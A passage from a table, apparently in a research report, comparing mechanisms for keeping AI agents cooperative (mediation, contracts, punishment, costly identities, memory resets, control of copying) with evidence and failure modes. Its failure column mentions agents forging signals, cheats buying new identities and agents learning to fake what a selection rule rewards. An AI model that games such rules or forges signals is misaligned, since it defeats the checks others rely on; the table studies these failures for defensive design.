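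| Mediation | The mediator's published rule | *CoopEval*: 0.695 before selection, 1.000 after | Agents that don't delegate, or a mediator that can't judge quality |
| Contracts | Enforcement, and enough money to pay | *CoopEval*: 0.801 before selection, 0.999 after | One-sided terms |
| Assortment and networks | Links between relatives or neighbors | *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*: a little assortment plus repetition | Forged signals, and copies that scatter |
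| Partner choice | Relationships, and a cost of starting again | Mainly theoretical models | Cheats that find new victims quickly |
| Punishment | Agents willing to pay for it | Warnakulasuriya and colleagues: six short runs | Free riders, weak penalties and bad rules |
| Costly or permanent names | Identity, including that of copies | Friedman and Resnick's proof and Feldman and Chuang's calculations | Honest newcomers pay, while rich cheats can afford new names |
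| Decay or caps on wealth | Recent earnings, but not old gains | Indirect, from models of stored wealth | Honest agents lose their savings too |
| Memory resets | Enough recent memory to recognize cheats | Indirect, from experiments on memory length | Victims forget, and shared files bring parasites back |
| Control of copying | Records of descent and of partners' gains | Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets | Agents that learn to fake what the rule rewards |
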